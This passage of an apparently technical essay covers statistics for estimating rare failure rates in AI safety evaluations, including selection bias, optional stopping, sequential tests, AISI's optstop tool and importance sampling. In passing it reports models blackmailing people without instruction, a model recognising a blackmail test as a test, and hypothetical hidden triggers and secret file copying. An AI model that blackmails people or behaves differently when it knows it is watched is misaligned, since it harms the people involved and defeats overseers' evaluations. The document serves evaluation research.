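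The existence argument is sound as long as its conclusion is limited to the scenario tested. A rate of 96 percent in a chosen scenario supports the claim that a model can blackmail someone without instructions to do so, and that it does so reliably in that situation, but not any claim about the share of companies in which an agent will resort to blackmail. Publishing the percentage without describing the search for the scenario encourages readers to draw that broader conclusion. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory work, which suggests hypotheses, from confirmatory work, which tests them. They accept that preliminary evidence can justify precautions, provided that researchers do not present it as settled.

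### Fixes tested on the prompts that failed

Selection can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts once each, and 20 fail. The developer retrains the model and tests it again on those 20. With an average failure rate of 2 percent and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, a prompt that failed once has a 31 percent chance of failing again. Even if the retraining changed nothing, only about six of the 20 would fail the second time, an apparent reduction of 69 percent.

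This is regression to the mean. The 20 prompts failed partly because they were risky and partly by bad luck, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next test. About 14 of the other 980 prompts would fail on a second run, so the total would be about 20 again. The right comparison is to rerun the old model on the 20 prompts with new samples. If the old model then fails on 31 percent and the new one on 15 percent, the fix has roughly halved the rate on those prompts.

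A fix can also work on the prompts a model failed on without working elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove agentic misalignment by training on thousands of scenarios similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate across three tests fell from 22 to 15 percent when the training examples only showed good behavior. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the reasons for that behavior, and to about 1 percent with more data. Yet this training did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated assessment.

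The researchers then tried training data much less like the test, consisting of examples of the model advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of this data lowered the test rate as much as 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios had. The test alone would not have distinguished the two fixes, but the model trained on the advice data also did better on the separate assessment.

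Regression to the mean follows from the arithmetic whenever failures are partly random. Few AI developers publish enough detail about how they retest a fix, so we don't know how often this effect has misled them. The Anthropic result is direct evidence for a related problem, in which real progress on familiar prompts does not carry over to others.

### Selection toward low rates

A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive from a researcher looking for a striking result. Suppose it tests ten versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 2 percent, on 200 samples each and advertises the version with the lowest measured rate. That rate will average about 0.65 percent, a third of the true rate, and has a 61 percent chance of being 0.5 percent or lower. Trying several graders or test sets and reporting the most favorable result can have the same effect.

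AI developers have an incentive to select low rates in this way and the freedom to do it, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, published a low rate together with the evidence that it was misleading. In *From 8B to Frontier*, the newest Claude and GPT models misbehaved in 0 to 1 percent of runs. That may be a real improvement. But the scenarios had been public for some time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the blackmail scenario as a test, so low rates on such well-known prompts are weak evidence of how models behave on less familiar ones.

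The two biases do not cancel, because outside researchers may overstate the rate of one behavior while a developer understates the rate of another. A reader cannot correct for either bias without knowing what each side tried.

### Estimating a rate after a search

The simplest remedy is to estimate a behavior's rate from different data than the data used to find it. New samples from the chosen scenario remove the part of the bias that comes from luck. To remove the rest, a team needs new prompts, chosen by a rule that does not depend on whether they elicit the behavior. For example, the team could describe the situation in general terms, generate 200 versions of it, and run every one, including those that look unpromising. The average rate across all 200 estimates the rate for that kind of situation, and the original scenario serves as an illustration.

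When new data would be too expensive, shrinkage can correct some of the bias. In the earlier example of partial pooling, the beta distribution of rates had the same effect as adding 50 samples with one hit among them. A scenario with four hits in 50 would then have an estimated rate of 5 percent instead of 8. If the distribution is right, this estimate needs no further correction, even if the scenario was picked because its observed rate was the highest. But the analyst must fit the distribution to all the scenarios tried, because a fit to only the published ones would be biased in the same way they are.

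If the publication threshold is known, another way to correct a reported rate is to find the true rate at which the average published result would equal the observed one. If teams publish only when they see three or more hits in 50 samples, four hits correspond to a rate of 5.6 percent instead of 8, and six hits to about 11.5 percent instead of 12. Three hits, the lowest publishable result, correspond to a rate near zero. The correction is largest for results that barely passed the threshold. This method is of little use when researchers publish whatever strikes them, because nobody can state the threshold.

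Pre-registration prevents some of the selection. Before collecting data, the researchers record the prompts, the grading rule and the rate they will use as the headline. They can still explore afterward and publish what they find if they label it separately. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* recommends pre-registration alongside larger studies and statistical methods that account for the bias. Gelman and Carlin suggest a pre-registered replication when a small study already exists. Summerfield and colleagues recommend pre-registration for work on scheming.

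Pre-registration does not help if a team registers ten studies and publishes one, so researchers should also report everything they tried. For a scenario search, they should report how many scenarios they wrote, how many they discarded and why, which models they used to refine them, and the number of hits and samples for each scenario. For a test of many behaviors, they should report every behavior, not just the one that changed most. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment by scoring eight models on eight behaviors instead of giving a single rate. Researchers should also report the starting rate. The models in that paper had baseline deception rates of 46 to 70 percent, so a high rate after fine-tuning would not by itself be evidence of much change.

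## Deciding when to stop sampling

A researcher looking for a strange behavior may keep sampling until the first failure (a sample that shows the behavior). If that happens on the 20th sample, a reported rate of one in 20 is unreliable because the usual formulas do not account for the failure having ended the search. Statisticians call it optional stopping when the results so far decide when data collection ends and the analysis ignores this.

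### Searches that end at the first failure

Let N be the number of samples up to and including the first failure. If each sample fails independently with probability p, the search ends at sample n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p. The average of the estimate 1/N over many searches is therefore

Σ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p / n = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

For a true rate of 1 percent, the average estimate is 4.7 percent. A few very short searches cause most of the error. In one search in 100, the first sample is a failure, which gives an estimate of 100 percent, and about one search in ten ends within ten samples. The median search takes 69 samples and gives an estimate of 1.4 percent. The relative error grows as the behavior gets rarer. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, the average estimate is 0.69 percent, almost seven times the true rate.

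This bias remains even if the researcher publishes every search. A single search can still give a valid confidence interval, but the interval is very wide. If the first failure comes on sample 69, for example, the exact 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 0.04 to 5.3 percent.

### Inverse sampling

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a better way to base a study's sample size on the number of failures observed. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), he considered a researcher who counts 1,000 blood cells to estimate how common one type is. If the answer is 20 percent, the standard error is 1.3 points, which is needlessly precise for many purposes. If it is 1 percent, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the result would not differ significantly from an estimate of 2 percent. The researcher must find about 100 cells of a rare type to get a standard error of a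 tenth of the rate, but cannot know how many cells to count in total without already knowing the rate.

Haldane's solution was to keep counting until a preset number of hits, r. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), he proved that the unbiased estimate is then

(r − 1) / (N − 1),

where N is the total number of samples.

Sampling stops at the r-th failure, so the last sample is always a failure, and the other r − 1 failures are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first N − 1 samples. Given N, the chance that the first sample was a failure is therefore (r − 1)/(N − 1). Averaged over all values of N, this must equal the overall chance that the first sample is a failure, which is p. The argument needs at least two failures. With r = 1, the formula gives zero for every search longer than one sample.

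If the tenth failure comes on sample 1,000, the estimate is 9/999, or 0.90 percent. For any true rate, the typical error after r failures is below 1/√(r − 2) of that rate, a bound cited by Mendo and Hernando (2010) in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*. The bound is 35 percent for ten failures and 10 percent for 102. Mendo and Hernando also derive an estimate that, with ten failures, is within a factor of 1.88 of the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, and prove that no other estimate based on ten failures can guarantee a smaller factor. In the example, the corresponding interval is 0.50 to 1.76 percent.

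The average number of samples is r/p, so ten failures take about 1,000 samples at a rate of 1 percent and 10,000 at 0.1 percent. If the model never fails, the sampling never ends, so a researcher with a limited budget can plan to stop at ten failures or 30,000 samples, whichever comes first. If sampling reaches 30,000 with only k failures, the right estimate is k/30,000, and the combined procedure remains unbiased. If k is zero, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.01 percent. Each sample should again come from a new, randomly chosen prompt.

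### Repeated looks at a comparison

Optional stopping also affects tests of whether two models differ. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models, runs a significance test at the 5 percent level after each batch of samples, and stops as soon as the result is significant. Each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the resulting false positive rates in 1969 for binomial, normal and exponential data. The figures below are for a normally distributed measurement and come from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at each test to keep the overall false positive rate at 5 percent.

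| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive at the 5% level | Corrected level for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time. Five looks at accumulating data do so less often because each look includes the data from earlier looks. But the chance of a false positive keeps growing with more looks, reaching 53 percent after 1,000, and a researcher who could continue forever would be certain to find a significant difference even if none exists.

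Pocock was addressing a practical problem. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analyzed their results while patients were still joining, and 22 of the 38 whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules had none. His example was a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last one, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other, for a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant if only one analysis had been planned, but with five the p-value had to be below 0.0158, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

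The correction works only if researchers decide the number of looks beforehand. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already stressed that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of looks. Pocock used the same threshold at every look. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes a later design by O'Brien and Fleming, which sets a much stricter threshold for early looks than for later ones. The later design suits a developer who wants to stop early only for a very large difference.

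Psychologists paid little attention to the problem until Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much flexible data collection, analysis and reporting could raise the false positive rate. Combining four common practices, one of which was collecting more data after checking the result, raised it from 5 to about 60 percent. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), the article shook the field, partly because it offered an explanation for a notorious 2011 study that seemed to find extrasensory perception.

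A large study has the same false positive rate as a small one if the researchers choose its size in advance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) begin a retrospective on their article with a paper that mistakenly cited it as a reason to avoid an unnecessarily large sample. The harm comes from choosing the size after seeing the results. In the earlier example, extending a test of absence from 299 to 473 samples after one failure raises the chance of passing a model with a 1 percent failure rate from 5 to 7.6 percent.

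### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every sample. It compares two hypotheses about the rate, here a low rate p₀ of 0.1 percent and a high rate p₁ of 1 percent. After n samples with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Sampling continues until L reaches an upper limit A, which supports the high rate, or a lower limit B, which supports the low one.

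To find A, consider all the sequences of results that end at the upper limit. Each is at least A times as probable under the high rate as under the low rate. The same must be true of their total probabilities. If α is the chance of wrongly choosing the high rate and β the chance of wrongly choosing the low one, then

1 − β ≥ A × α, so α ≤ (1 − β)/A.

Wald therefore set A = (1 − β)/α and, by the same argument, B = β/(1 − α). If both error rates are 5 percent, A is 19 and B is 1/19. These limits are approximate because L usually passes a limit without exactly equaling it.

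Taking logarithms turns the test into a running sum that starts at 0 and stops at 2.944 or −2.944, since ln(19) = 2.944. Each failure adds ln(10), or 2.303, and each clean sample subtracts 0.00905. A run without failures therefore reaches the lower limit after 2.944/0.00905 samples, which rounds up to 326. One failure is not enough to reach the upper limit, but two failures reach it if the second comes by sample 185.

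| Failures so far | Choose 0.1% at sample | Choose 1% if the latest failure comes by sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | not possible |
| 2 | 837 | 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | 440 |

An exact calculation puts the test's error rate at 2.3 percent when the behavior's true rate is 0.1 percent and at 5.1 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. The test takes about 415 samples on average in the first case and about 250 in the second. The smallest fixed-size test that keeps both error rates below 5 percent takes 628 samples.

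Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test applies Wald's method and saves up to 40 percent of samples on average, but the saving depends on which fixed-size test it is compared with. A model that never fails always passes the test above after 326 samples. That is 48 percent fewer than the 628 samples of the larger fixed-size test, but 27 more than the 299 needed by the one that allows no failures. The extra samples make the sequential test less likely to reject a good model by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent passes it about 98 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the 299-sample test.

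Wald's test is weakest when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At a true rate of 0.39 percent, the likelihood ratio drifts toward neither limit, the test takes about 530 samples on average, and it chooses the low rate 56 percent of the time. Passing is therefore evidence against a rate of 1 percent, but only weak evidence about whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.3 percent. The test ends with probability one, but it has no maximum length, and a hospital or an AI developer needs one to set a budget. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates this problem when it suggests that the test was never widely adopted in medicine because it would continue forever if the truth lay between the hypotheses.

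### Confidence sequences and e-values

Wald's test gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who wants an interval for the true rate can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever sampling stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary 95 percent interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, the chance that even one of its intervals misses the true rate is at most 5 percent.

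The construction uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. To test a candidate rate m, the bettor starts with one dollar. In the notation of *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), each sample multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ × (y − m),

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the sample. If the true rate is m, then y − m is zero on average, so the expected wealth stays at one dollar. Someone who plans to stop on reaching 20 dollars can't succeed more than one time in 20, or the expected wealth would exceed one dollar. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the bettor looks. The confidence sequence at any moment consists of all the candidate rates against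 which the bettor's wealth is still below 20 dollars.

For a candidate rate of 1 percent, setting λ to −0.909 multiplies the wealth by 1.009 after a clean sample and by 0.1 after a failure. These factors are the reciprocals of the steps in Wald's likelihood ratio. The wealth reaches 20 dollars after 332 clean samples, compared with 299 for the fixed-size test. A larger bet could reach 20 dollars in 299 clean samples, but it would lose everything at the first failure.

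A full confidence sequence needs more samples because the bettor doesn't know which rate is true and has to divide the dollar among many bets. The table shows the intervals that result from two ways of dividing it, alongside an ordinary interval, all after 1,000 samples. In the second row, the bettor spreads the dollar evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent. In the third, the bettor concentrates it on low rates, using a beta distribution with a mean of 1 percent.

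| 95% interval | 0 failures in 1,000 | 10 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 0.37% | 0.48 to 1.83% |
| Confidence sequence, even bets | 0 to 0.99% | 0.21 to 2.79% |
| Confidence sequence, bets on low rates | 0 to 0.54% | 0.34 to 2.21% |

With even bets and ten failures, the interval is about twice as wide as the ordinary one, and matching the ordinary width would take about four times as many samples. Concentrating the bets on low rates recovers more than half of the loss. The distribution of bets resembles a Bayesian prior, but a bad choice only widens the intervals. The coverage guarantee still holds as long as the researcher chooses the distribution before seeing the data.

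Comparing two models this way can require few extra samples. If both models receive the same number of samples and the new model fails half as often as the old one, each failure has a two-thirds probability of coming from the old model. A bettor who doesn't know which model is worse puts 50 cents on each possibility and stakes a third of the money at each failure. The total reaches 20 dollars after about 67 failures on average. The fixed-size test from earlier needed 70 failures and still missed the difference 20 percent of the time. But if the models are equally safe, the bettor will usually never reach 20 dollars, so this design also needs a maximum sample size.

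Hsu and Shekhar tried to narrow the intervals faster by choosing which questions to ask. Their method uses earlier models' results to predict how a new model will do on each question, and picks the questions expected to provide the most evidence. Wrong predictions make the intervals narrow more slowly but do not affect their coverage. On some of their synthetic data sets, picking questions at random worked better than the adaptive rules. Predictions are likely to be even less reliable for a rare behavior that earlier models hardly ever showed.

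### The Bayesian argument that stopping rules are irrelevant

Many Bayesian statisticians think the stopping rule doesn't matter, because a researcher's intentions about when to stop are not evidence about the model. Suppose the model's failure rate is p, and a researcher sees one failure in 69 samples, on the last sample. If the plan was to draw 69 samples, the probability of exactly one failure is 69 × p × (1 − p)⁶⁸. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, the probability of stopping at sample 69 is p × (1 − p)⁶⁸. The factor of 69 does not depend on p, so it cancels when the analyst updates the prior, and both plans lead to the same conclusions about p.

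The mathematics is correct, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the prior. With a uniform prior, a true rate of 1 percent and 100 samples fixed in advance, the 95 percent credible interval contains the true rate 92 percent of the time. If the researcher instead stops at the first failure, the interval contains it only 79 percent of the time, because every search that ends within 23 samples gives an interval entirely above 1 percent. If true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, better coverage at other rates would make up for this and the average would be 95 percent under either plan, but nobody expects rates of lying or sabotage to be spread that way. The stopping rule therefore matters in practice, because it affects how much a poor prior reduces coverage.

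Comparisons between models are even more vulnerable. With a flat prior, a credible interval for the difference is nearly the same as a confidence interval. A researcher who samples until the interval excludes zero will eventually succeed, even if the models are identical. Bayesians can reply that a flat prior gives zero probability to the models being exactly equal, and that anyone who thinks they might be should use a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses.

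*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. If the null hypothesis specifies the rate exactly and the analyst fixes the prior for the alternative in advance, the Bayes factor against the null is an e-value. When the null is true, it then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how many times the analyst checks the data. This guarantee does not automatically apply to the null hypothesis that two models have the same unknown rate, because that hypothesis does not specify the rate.

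The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the Bayesian premise. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that the strength of evidence depends on how often the procedure that produced it would mislead. If a procedure was bound to find a difference, finding one is no evidence that the difference exists. Drug trials have settled on a compromise. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes designs that use Bayesian probabilities to decide when to stop, but set the thresholds so that the chance of a false positive at any look stays below a fixed level. AI developers have the same reason as drug companies to set thresholds this way, because outsiders who do not share a developer's prior still need to know how often its procedure would pass an unsafe model.

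### Optstop

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a free tool for deciding during an evaluation when to stop sampling. AISI's *Optimal stopping* gives cost as the motive, since some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens. The main rule stops sampling when the 97 percent credible interval for the model's success rate is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points. A second rule stops it when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies both rules to repeats of one prompt and, using a hierarchical model, to a whole set of prompts.

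Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the tool optstop in nine settings, one for each combination of three kinds of score and three performance levels (low, medium and high). Each setting had 200 prompts, with ten samples per prompt. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the samples, and the scores at those stopping points differed from the final scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. For yes-or-no scores, which most safety tests use, it would have skipped 59 to 84 percent.

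Part of the saving came from the original plan, which took ten samples per prompt. Sampling each prompt that many times adds little to an estimate of a population average, so optstop would have saved less against a plan with fewer samples per prompt, as Pilditch acknowledges. Comparing the full and shortened runs also cannot reveal errors that they share. In a separate simulation with known rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94 percent of the time did so only about 80 percent of the time. Pilditch replies that optstop guarantees a narrow interval, not a particular coverage, but most readers will assume both.

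The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5 percent, and a target width of 5 points is far too coarse for a behavior much rarer than that. The interval also narrows quickly when the behavior doesn't appear. With a uniform prior and independent samples, 68 samples without the behavior are enough to reach the target. If the true rate is 1 percent, half of all runs would still not have shown the behavior after 68 samples.

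For this reason, when the estimated rate is below 1 percent, Pilditch's optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 point. In the same simple calculation, this raises the number of clean samples needed to stop from 68 to 348. That helps when the true rate is 1 percent, but a model with a rate of 0.1 percent would still have a 71 percent chance of producing 348 clean samples.

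None of the nine settings triggered the caution, so Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data. In the data set with the lowest rate, 0.65 percent of the 2,000 outcomes were successes. Without the caution, sampling stopped after 120 samples with an estimate of 2.7 percent, about four times too high. With it, sampling continued to 910 samples and the estimate was 0.8 percent. Factors of 10 and 50 used most of the 2,000 samples for little further gain.

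However, this test applied the extra caution to any estimated rate below 10 percent, whereas the default threshold is 1 percent. The estimate after 120 samples was 2.7 percent, so if the tool checks that same estimate, the default settings would have let sampling stop there without extra caution. The test therefore shows that the caution works once it is triggered, but not that the default settings trigger it in time.

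The hierarchical model also has a minimum rate of 0.25 percent (one in 400) for each prompt, which keeps the computation stable. The estimated average therefore cannot fall below one in 400, however many clean samples the evaluator collects. This makes no difference to a test of mathematical ability, but most of the rates that matter for severe harms are below that minimum.

Stopping early on individual prompts can bias the estimated failure rate. AISI's *Early Stopping*, a guide to the evaluation software Inspect, suggests skipping the remaining repeats of a prompt after several consistent results. Suppose each prompt fails 5 percent of the time, and the evaluator plans ten samples per prompt but stops after three if all of them are clean. The first three will all be clean 86 percent of the time. Averaging the measured rates across many such prompts would then give about 2.0 percent instead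 of 5, because the rule counts every early failure but misses most of the later ones. Using only the first three samples from every prompt would give an unbiased average. A hierarchical model can also reduce the error, since it gives less weight to three clean samples than to ten.

Optstop requires prompts to be in random order, but Inspect does not shuffle them by default. If a safety test groups its prompts by topic, stopping early could leave out entire topics, including the only one on which the model fails.

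An evaluator can check most of this before relying on the tool, because optstop can run in a "shadow mode" that completes every planned sample and only records where it would have stopped. For a rare behavior, the number to check is how many failures came after that point. A target number of failures, with a maximum number of samples, also suits rare behaviors better than a target interval width in percentage points. An interval 1 point wide is precise for a rate of 20 percent, but it is too wide to distinguish one failure in 200 samples from one in 20,000.

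## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within about 10 percent by direct sampling would take roughly 100 billion samples, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. But a count of failures leaves out much of what a researcher can learn from a model. The model's token probabilities show how likely each response was, and some responses come closer to failing than others. Several recent methods use this information to estimate the rates of failures that would almost never appear in a test of practical size.

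A behavior can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because it seldom appears in the responses to any one prompt. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple case of the first kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a random prompt would make one particular token the model's most likely next token. Later work has studied whole responses and harmful behavior.

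### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast the per-sample rate of a behavior on the worst prompt a model will receive in deployment. They start with the rate on each test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability. These rates may range from one in a billion to one in a thousand even if no test prompt has produced the behavior, and the spread gives some indication of how high the rate could go with more prompts.

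The researchers convert each rate p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and can take any value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. The share of prompts with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is large:

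ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, about one belongs to the top 1/n, so setting S to 1/n gives a forecast for the worst prompt:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Since a is negative, the score rises steadily with ln n, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The tenth highest is roughly the highest rate we would expect among 100 prompts. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts therefore changes the exponent of the rate from −6 to −4, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by two thirds.

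| Number of prompts | Rate on the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast in this example is sensitive to chance because it uses only two points. If the worst test prompt had a rate of 0.003 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7 percent to about 0.3 percent. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

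### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate for any of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the behavior was one fixed sentence or keyword, because the probability of a fixed text can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

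The extreme-value method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error of the extreme-value method fell to a factor of about 20. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the extreme-value method underestimated the worst rate 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

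Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28 percent must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The typical forecast was therefore useful, but the method gives no error bars, so a developer could not have known in advance which forecasts would fail badly.

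A smaller test more closely resembled a real safety evaluation. The researchers drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a keyword anywhere. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But the rates in this test were much higher, and a forecast has less room to be off by a large factor when the true rate is, say, 40 percent.

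Deployment sizes in these experiments were at most about a thousand times the test size. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, since the line on the chart only has to be a little longer. Their expectation is reasonable if the same mechanism produces failures at every scale. But if one prompt in a million contains a hidden trigger that always causes the behavior, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary prompts provide no information about it.

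### Black-box tail estimation

Outside auditors usually cannot see token probabilities, and estimating a small rate by repeated sampling takes many responses per prompt. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method that needs only prompts and responses. They use it to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power.

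The method is subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the failure probabilities of structures. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The calculation went as follows:

1. Among responses to 1,000 random prompts, the longest tenth had at least 492 tokens.
2. Starting from those 100 prompts, the researchers made small random changes, keeping a change only if the response still had at least 492 tokens. In the resulting set of 1,000, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens.
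3. Repeating this from 1,022 tokens raised the threshold to 2,243.
4. In the set above 2,243 tokens, 23.3 percent of responses reached 6,000.

The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary samples would contain less than one response showing the behavior on average.

Subset simulation needs a measure of how close each response came to the target. Response length is one such measure, but there may be none for whether an agent secretly copied a file. The random prompts are also very unlike real ones, since each is a string of 40 tokens that the method picks using the vocabulary of a small open model. Replacing the small model changed one estimate by a factor of about 56. Claude's safety filter also blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled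 comparisons between models, not as estimates of how common the behavior is in use. In four cases, they compared the average of five runs with direct sampling, and each time it fell within the 95 percent interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

One can apply the same idea to unfinished responses to a single prompt by copying those that seem to be heading toward the behavior. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) measures progress using the model's internal activity. A poor measure of progress can make the estimate almost useless. For an event in that paper with a directly measured rate of 9.1 in 100,000, one measure gave an estimate of 8.1 with a spread of 1.1, while another gave 12.4 with a spread of 25.7.

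### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare output's probability by drawing responses from a different model that produces it more often, then correcting for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, let q(y) be the same probability for an altered model, and let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The rate of harmful responses is

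Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × h(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model, in which each harmful response counts as its weight, p(y)/q(y), instead of 1. A researcher with access to both models can calculate the weight by multiplying the token probabilities under each model and dividing the first product by the second. This average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate, provided that the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can.

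Suppose the original model responds to a prompt with harmful answer A once in 100,000 samples and harmful answer B nine times in 100,000, for a total failure rate of 0.01 percent. The table shows two altered models that a researcher might use.

| Altered model | Frequency of A | Weight of A | Frequency of B | Weight of B | Usual estimate from 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both answers equally | 5% | 0.0002 | 45% | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
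| Raises almost only A | 50% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.001% |

With the first altered model, about half of the 100 samples are harmful and each harmful one counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is 0.01 percent with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about a million samples for the same precision.

With the second, answer B has a 99 percent chance of never appearing in 100 samples. The estimate is then about 0.001 percent, a tenth of the true rate, with a standard error of only 0.0001 percentage points, and nothing in the data suggests that anything is missing. In the remaining 1 percent of runs, a single B raises the estimate to about 0.9 percent, roughly 90 times the true rate. These rare overestimates bring the average over all runs to the true rate, although almost every individual estimate is wrong.

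Analysts often check the effective number of samples, which falls when a few weights dominate. This check cannot detect the problem, because the altered model did not produce the responses that would have had large weights. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot confirm that a test has covered all the ways of failing.

Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a valid 95 percent lower limit on the true rate, however poor the altered model is. This is because the estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it can be 20 or more times the true rate at most 5 percent of the time. A developer needs an upper limit to claim that a model is safe, and that requires an assumption about coverage.

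### Weights in long responses

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. If the ratios vary independently by about 10 percent from token to token, 1,000 responses of 10 tokens each are about as informative as 900 equally weighted ones. At 100 tokens, they are about as informative as 370. At 1,000 tokens, a few enormous weights determine the estimate, so it takes more than 20,000 responses to match one equally weighted response. An agent can easily write tens of thousands of tokens in one run.

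Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the altered model for only the first part of a response and letting the original model finish it, so the ratio for every later token is exactly 1. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities. Both techniques keep the altered model close to the original but make it less likely to produce rare failures, so they search for the combination that gives the most stable estimates.

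### Rates near one in 10,000

Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They compared importance sampling with the 10,000 direct samples per request described earlier. Importance sampling generally agreed with the direct results while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. On small sets of ordinary prompts that invited flattery or made-up facts, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behavior.

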